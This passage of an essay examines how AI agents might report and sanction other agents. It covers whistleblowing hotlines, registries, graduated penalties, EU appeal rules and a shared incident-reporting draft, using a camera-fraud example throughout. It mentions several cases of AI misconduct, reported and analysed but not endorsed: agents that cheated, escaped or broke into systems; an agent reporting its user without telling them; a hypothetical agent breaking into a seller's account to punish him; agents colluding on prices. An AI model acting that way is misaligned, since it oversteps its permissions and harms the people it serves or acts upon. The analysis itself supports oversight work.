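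An agent that puts its report in a web address has limited space, because many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters. One request can carry a summary but not a folder of evidence. Any system that records the web traffic on the way may also store the report. OpenAI warns its models that GET requests containing sensitive user data have side effects, and an agent reporting a fraud could easily send such data.

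The other hotline, for agents with full internet access, provides a one-line command that an agent can run from a terminal without a browser or email address. According to Begeek, it also accepts reports from people, and reports can be made public.

Begeek gives no results from either hotline and doesn't explain what happens after a report arrives, so it's hard to judge them. If a knowledgeable person reads each report and contacts the company responsible, a hotline could shorten incidents that might otherwise go unnoticed for weeks. But if a false report becomes public before anyone checks it, the accused may suffer the same harm as from a false warning. The camera seller could have his agent submit reports about an honest rival, and a hotline that is easy to use would make that easier.

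The hotlines are also a poor fit for the camera case. They were set up after agents cheated, escaped or broke into systems, to alert humans to agents that are out of control, but the seller's agent is doing what its owner wants. An AI researcher who received the report could do little except pass it on, while a marketplace's fraud department could close the seller's account.

Developers' rules are a further obstacle. OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid whistleblowing, which would apparently include a model contacting a hotline on its own initiative. Anthropic wants Claude to report rogue AI systems to its own principals, and an outside hotline isn't one of them. The agents most likely to use the hotlines may therefore be those whose owners or developers have told them to, or those that don't follow their developers' rules.

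Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to the idea of training agents to monitor one another. According to Begeek, he worries that it could establish bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would rather give agents examples of good cooperation to learn from. But an agent could learn to cooperate with honest agents and still report a break-in.

### Reports about strangers and reports about one's own user

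The general argument for AI whistleblowing concerns an agent's own organisation. In an example from the essay *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an agent at a company traces a suspicious change to its own user. It finds that the user has also switched off alerts about unauthorised access and added an unexplained route for sending data outside the company. The agent reports this through an internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user.

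The essay assumes that whistleblowing is desirable in general and argues that AI systems could do it effectively, partly because they see the evidence. Research agents can read a company's files and Slack messages, and monitoring systems can read the logs of people and other AIs. The essay also argues that the closest alternatives have shortcomings.

This is a good argument for internal reports, but it doesn't carry over easily to reports about strangers. In the essay's example, the company deployed the agent and set up the channel, so the agent is telling one of its principals about another. The buyer's agent has no employer in common with the seller and can't read the seller's files, and whoever receives its report may never have agreed to investigate such matters.

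The error objection is therefore stronger for reports about strangers. An investigator at the company can look at the disabled alerts and ask the user to explain them. The marketplace can ask the seller about his stock photo, but a stranger's hotline or a group of other shoppers' agents probably can't. Since honest sellers greatly outnumber frauds, many of these reports could be about innocent people.

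The objection about trust applies mainly when an agent reports its own user. A comment under a post by Kulveit on the AI Alignment Forum compares a reporting channel to an expensive consultant who puts a tape recorder on the table at a meeting. The client would stop sharing information the consultant needs and would wonder how competent the consultant was.

Some users reacted this way when they learned that OpenAI passes some conversations to the police. The company monitors ChatGPT automatically. If a human reviewer finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, the company may refer the case to law enforcement. Futurism quotes Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, who pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and could lose confidentiality if AI systems reported their queries.

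The buyer's agent wouldn't betray this kind of confidence by reporting the seller, because he never hired it or trusted it with his secrets. Still, if a slow or clumsy answer can lead to a report, even an honest seller may tell his agent to answer as few questions as possible, which would make real frauds harder to spot.

Privacy matters in both cases. The digital rights group Fight for the Future addresses its open letter *AI SNITCHES* to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its signatories say that agentic AI, as many of these companies are building it, will never have a place in their digital lives. They point to the American government's collection of personal data from social media and driving records, and its use of that data against dissent. They mainly fear that an agent with access to someone's private life could become another source of such data for the state.

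That fear is mostly about an agent informing on its own user, but a report about a stranger can expose the user too. To show that the camera is fake, the buyer's agent would have to hand over messages about the sale, which may include the buyer's name, her address and how much she can spend. The loss of privacy is worse if a patient's agent reports an online pharmacy for selling fake medicine, because the report may reveal the patient's illness.

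Levine's worry about surveillance is strongest when agents report on strangers. An agent that reports only on its own user watches one person, but if it also reports on the 50 sellers it deals with each week, it watches 51. Millions of such agents could cover most of a country's trade, and a government could use their reports to find people who sell banned books as easily as people who sell fake cameras.

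The buyer could avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what her agent may report. She might let it report suspected fraud to the marketplace without revealing her address, and require it to ask her before telling anyone else. The agent could then warn the marketplace at once, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that an early warning can prevent much of the harm. A general instruction to act boldly would be much riskier, because the agent would have to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and how sure it needs to be.

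## What safeguards would make peer sanctions accountable?

After the buyer's agent reports the camera listing, somebody has to decide whether the report is true, how severely to respond and who pays if it was wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI*, the November 2026 proposal by Blycha and colleagues, would let agents make many of these decisions under contracts that their owners sign in advance.

1. Owners register their agents. The registry links each agent to an identified person or company. Its public entry shows that such a person exists, but only the registrar keeps the name.
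2. An agent that sees another agent break the rules records the breach. A clause in a contract between the two owners, or in its own owner's instructions, tells it to.
3. The breach is checked against evidence from both sides.
4. Each agent that deals with the offender narrows its dealings in proportion to the breach. A buyer's agent might cut the most it will pay him from $300 to $50.
5. When the offender has put things right, the other agents restore his agent's standing.

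The third step is the difficult one. In the proposal, software on each side of a deal checks every action against the contract, then signs a record of the version of the rules it applied and its decision. Comparing the two records shows whether both sides used the same rules, so neither owner has to trust the other's account. But matching records don't prove that the camera exists. If the contract allows camera sales, both sides' software could approve this sale even if there is no camera. The messages would be better evidence, but the software keeps their contents only if the owners agreed beforehand.

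The signed records also help trace a sanction to a person. Suppose the seller's agent creates a helper to post the listing, then deletes the helper. The registry lists the helper under the agent that created it, so the records still link it to the seller. The registrar can also refuse to register new agents for someone whose earlier agents lost their authority, which would make whitewashing harder. The buyer is accountable too, because wrongly restricting another agent can put her in breach of contract.

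A registered name doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) imagines an agent that passes every check and inherits itself when its owner dies. The registry still shows a verified human owner, but there is nobody to sue. That scenario is speculative, but a fraudster could do something similar now by paying someone to register as the owner. Owners who never register can't be held accountable either, though registered agents can refuse to deal with them.

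### The hunter who put his net in front

The proposal models peer sanctions on an episode from Colin Turnbull's *The Forest People* (1961), a book about the BaMbuti, who hunt in the Ituri forest of central Africa. A hunter named Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's, so the animals the band was driving reached him first. The others took the meat back. Nobody would speak to him for several hours, a youth refused him a chair, and the women and children laughed at him. That night he joined the singing and was one of the group again.

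Blycha and colleagues note that anyone could apply this sanction, even a youth against an accomplished hunter, and that it ended once Cephu rejoined the band. The equivalent for agents might be a junior agent refusing a request from the agent that coordinates its work. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, and use the episode only for its structure.

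Blycha and colleagues don't know whether disapproval would work on agents. It might, since language models learn from human text, but the effect could differ between a coordinator, a helper that exists for one task and a stranger's agent. It is also unknown how many false or collusive reports a duty to report would produce. A simulation of the wider system is running on a supercomputer, but its results have not appeared. Blycha and colleagues also invite commercial discussions with governments and companies that want to use the system, which is another reason to wait for the results.

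Cephu felt the snub himself and had to live with the people who delivered it. But if agents snub the camera seller's agent, the seller may not notice until his sales fall, and he can replace the agent with one that has no memory of the snub.

### Starting small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar restraint in communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that the lasting ones usually had graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences. A small penalty reminds an offender of the rule without driving out someone who made a mistake or had a bad year, and it reassures everyone else that violations are noticed.

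*Deliberative Curation* adapts this idea to agents. Its penalties start with a warning and rise through slower access and suspension to a ban. Because some agents won't remember a warning, the platform enforces each restriction itself and lets agents and their operators look up their standing. For more severe penalties, it notifies the operator, who can pause, fix and resume the agent.

The protocol quarantines faulty agents, which reduces their influence for a limited time but doesn't count as an offence. It treats random errors as a sign of a fault, and errors that consistently lean one way as a sign of intent. This distinction would be harder to draw in a marketplace, where an agent that promises one camera to two buyers may simply be unreliable, even though its mistake brings in money for its owner.

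*Deliberative Curation* tested parts of the protocol on 100 scripted agents. When 10% were malicious, 82.6% of the contributions the group accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. When 20% were malicious, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most, and removing this step lowered the share of good contributions by more than eight percentage points. Agents that confirm an accusation should therefore probably reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

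The test provides no evidence about the sanctions, because they didn't trigger in any run. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3% of honest or faulty agents received serious sanctions in the milder scenario and 6.8% in the harsher one. It gives the same percentages with sanctions switched off, so these percentages can't be the error rate of a working system.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a public document that sets out the penalties and how an agent can regain good standing. A program enforces the document and records each enforcement action in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A sanction deters cheating only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain, so a camera dealer who gains an extra $260 by cheating and has a 50% chance of getting caught would have to lose more than $520.

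The experiment used simulated markets in which agents could raise their profits by jointly limiting production. With the enforced rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. A one-sentence ban did stop the sham coffee sales in the simulation by Sugiura and colleagues, so such instructions seem to work only in some settings. The collusion experiment supports published rules and reliable enforcement. But a central program imposed the penalties, and the agents colluded for their own profit, so the experiment doesn't show that peers could enforce such rules against an agent with a harmful owner.

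### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

These proposals share several safeguards, and each has a price.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed evidence | Invented messages and later denials | Some privacy, and a signed message can still be a lie |
| Notice to the owner | Sanctions that an honest owner never hears about | A fraudster gets a warning |
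| Short temporary blocks | Lasting harm from a hasty decision | Honest sellers lose a few sales, and a fraudster can wait |
| Independent confirmation | One agent's mistake becoming everyone's | Time, and some guilty sellers escape |
| Appeal to a human | Mistakes that many models share | Wages and delay |
| Expiry of records | Permanent punishment for an old or mistaken finding | Repeat offenders get another chance |
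| Penalties for false reports | Smears by rivals | Honest witnesses may stay silent |
| A named party liable for each sanction | Wrongful sanctions that nobody compensates | Insurance, and fewer agents willing to act |

Short blocks are useful because they need much less evidence than permanent ones. Suppose an honest dealer sells one camera a day at a profit of $20, so a 48-hour hold costs him $40. If the same hold would stop a fraudster from taking another $280, it prevents more harm than it causes, on average, whenever the chance of guilt is above 12.5%. A single check that is right 31% of the time meets that threshold, though it fell far short of the 88% needed for a lasting blocklist entry.

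A short block also gives an honest dealer little reason to evade it. If a new account costs $50, he would rather lose $40 to the block and keep his name. If the block lasted two weeks and cost him $280, opening a new account would be cheaper. But a rival could ruin him by making a new accusation every two days, so the marketplace needs a limit on repeated reports. *Deliberative Curation* limits both how many disputes one agent can file in a given period and how often anyone can dispute the same item.

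Penalties for false reports are harder to get right. If 31% of an honest agent's accusations hold up and it pays a fine for each of the others, the agent loses money by reporting unless the reward for a correct report is more than 2.2 times the fine. Formal complaints did badly in Ng and Shen's market, where accusers paid a fee and risked a fine. A fairer rule would punish invented evidence and repeated baseless reports, but not honest mistakes.

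Appeals to a human work only if the human pays attention. Blycha and colleagues warn that people who approve many requests get tired and start approving them by reflex. Their system records each approval under a person's name, which shows whom to blame but doesn't improve the decision.

Some human sanctions already expire. Idowu and colleagues report that the World Bank barred one contractor for two years and another for four and a half for collusion combined with fraud or corruption. For agents, they propose three levels of sanction, which are restriction to low-value dealings, removal for a fixed time and, for repeated or severe violations, a permanent ban. A lasting ban would have to name the agent's owner, because a developer could present a slightly changed agent as a new one.

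Making someone liable for each sanction also discourages agents from assuming they have a right to do whatever they technically can. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that just because a firm can block access doesn't mean it may lawfully do so. Its example is LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's pages. More than five years passed before a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual restrictions, and a small seller whom agents have wrongly blocked can't wait that long.

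### The European Union's rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts someone's posts, listings or account to give them reasons no later than when the restriction starts. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can object. It doesn't owe reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, but a seller with one suspicious listing would normally get them.

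The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. That body normally has to decide within 90 days, and the user pays little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to obey the decision.

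Many of the platform restrictions that users challenge are overturned on review. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in cases they closed.

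These aren't error rates for all restrictions. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and an outside body may side with the user because the platform didn't supply the disputed content. Still, 30% of 165 million is nearly 50 million decisions that might have stayed in place if nobody could appeal.

The Act also deals with false accusations. If someone frequently submits clearly unfounded reports, platforms must suspend handling that person's reports, but only after a warning. This protects someone who is wrong once, and it would be a good rule for agents. However, the Act regulates platforms, so it doesn't apply to a buyer's agent that declines a deal, and it may not cover a blocklist that agents keep among themselves. Small platforms are also exempt from the rules on complaints and outside dispute resolution.

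### Sharing reports of agent incidents

A reviewing body sees only the cases that reach it, so companies have proposed pooling what they learn from agents' misconduct. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors.

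According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information or kept probing a target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report some near misses and preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials. The first confidential report would be due within four business days, a public factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour deadline for notifying customers.

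SAFE is designed for security failures, so the camera fraud would probably not count. But if the buyer's agent broke into the seller's account to punish him, the agent's operator, if a member, would have to report the break-in. This would apply even if the agent believed the seller was a fraudster, because the draft says that intent doesn't decide whether an incident is reportable.

SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, an NVIDIA executive told Axios. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to NASA's system can usually avoid a penalty, but SAFE gives companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose, so some may not report their worst incidents. In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, which made it a nonbinding draft.

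### The camera seller's case from start to finish

A marketplace could combine these safeguards in a procedure like the one below. It assumes that payments go through the marketplace and that the buyer has allowed her agent to report suspected fraud. All the times are illustrative except the last, which follows the Digital Services Act.

| Time after the suspicious photo | What happens | Who decides |
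| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | The agent declines the camera and saves the signed messages | Buyer's agent |
| 1 minute | It reports the listing to the marketplace and nobody else | Buyer's agent, with her permission |
| 1 hour | The marketplace checks other evidence, such as the account's delivery history. If that also looks bad, it hides the listing and freezes the money from it for 48 hours | Marketplace software |
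| Same moment | The seller receives the reasons and a request for proof, sent to him as well as to his agent | Marketplace software |
| 48 hours | A person restores the listing, extends the hold once with reasons, or finds fraud | Marketplace reviewer |
| 14 days | Someone else decides any appeal | Second reviewer |
| 90 days | An outside body decides any further dispute | Certified dispute body |

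During the hold, other agents see that the listing is under review, not that the seller is a fraudster. The notice does warn a fraudulent seller, but he can't collect the money in the meantime. The notice also leaves out the buyer's name so that the seller can't retaliate.

An honest seller could send a new photo with the serial number. Image generators can fake such a photo, so the reviewer might instead ask him to take the camera to a parcel shop for inspection. Once he has proved that the camera exists, the marketplace restores the listing, deletes the accusation and tells everyone who saw the hold that he has been cleared.

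The same review can distinguish the three kinds of agent that looked alike to the buyer. If login records show that an outsider took over the account, the marketplace secures it and records nothing against the owner. If the agent promised one camera to two buyers, the owner gets a warning that expires after six months and must fix the agent before it can sell again. If the agent's instructions told it to sell a camera the seller never had, the marketplace closes his account, refunds the buyers and sends the signed evidence to the police. The seller could withhold or forge the instructions, so the reviewer will sometimes have to judge from his conduct alone.

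Silence is harder to interpret, because a seller who doesn't reply may be a fraudster or a student who is away for the weekend. The reviewer could extend the hold, but should not treat silence as proof of fraud.

The order of the steps is a compromise between speed and fairness. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, longer conversations made fraudsters far more successful, so a marketplace that waited two days before acting would leave many buyers unprotected. The refusal and the hold therefore come first, because the marketplace can easily undo a hold. Closing an account or naming someone as a fraudster can wait until a person has heard the seller. Escrow would further ease the conflict between speed and fairness, as mediation did in Ng and Shen's market, because a buyer whose money is safe can wait for the facts.

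### Who runs the review, and who pays for it?

Human review and compensation can cost little. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, a single check flagged 90 fraudulent agents and 198 honest ones. If a person spent half an hour on each case at $30 an hour, the 288 reviews would cost $4,320. Paying each honest seller $40 for the hold would add $7,920. The total of $12,240, about $1.22 per agent, would be worth paying if each hold on a fraudster saved one buyer $280, or $25,200 altogether. These figures leave out appeals, which would take longer, and any seller's losses above $40.

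A marketplace is well placed to run the first review because it has the messages, the payment records and the power to refund. It could cover the cost with a small fee on each sale. But it shouldn't make the final decision, because it has a stake in the outcome. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay most of the cost of disputes heard by outside bodies, which keeps appeals affordable for users. A dispute body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to attract complaints, so regulators have to check its independence.

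Agents that meet outside any marketplace have no obvious reviewer. A public registry could provide one, funded by registration fees, but these could keep out people like the student with one camera to sell. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the registrar must be independent of the companies that keep agents' records and apply the rules. They also see a neutrality problem when the two owners live in different countries, because each may distrust a reviewer from the other's country. If each owner picked their own reviewer, the rulings could conflict, and agents would lose the common public judgement that Hadfield and Weingast's theory depends on.
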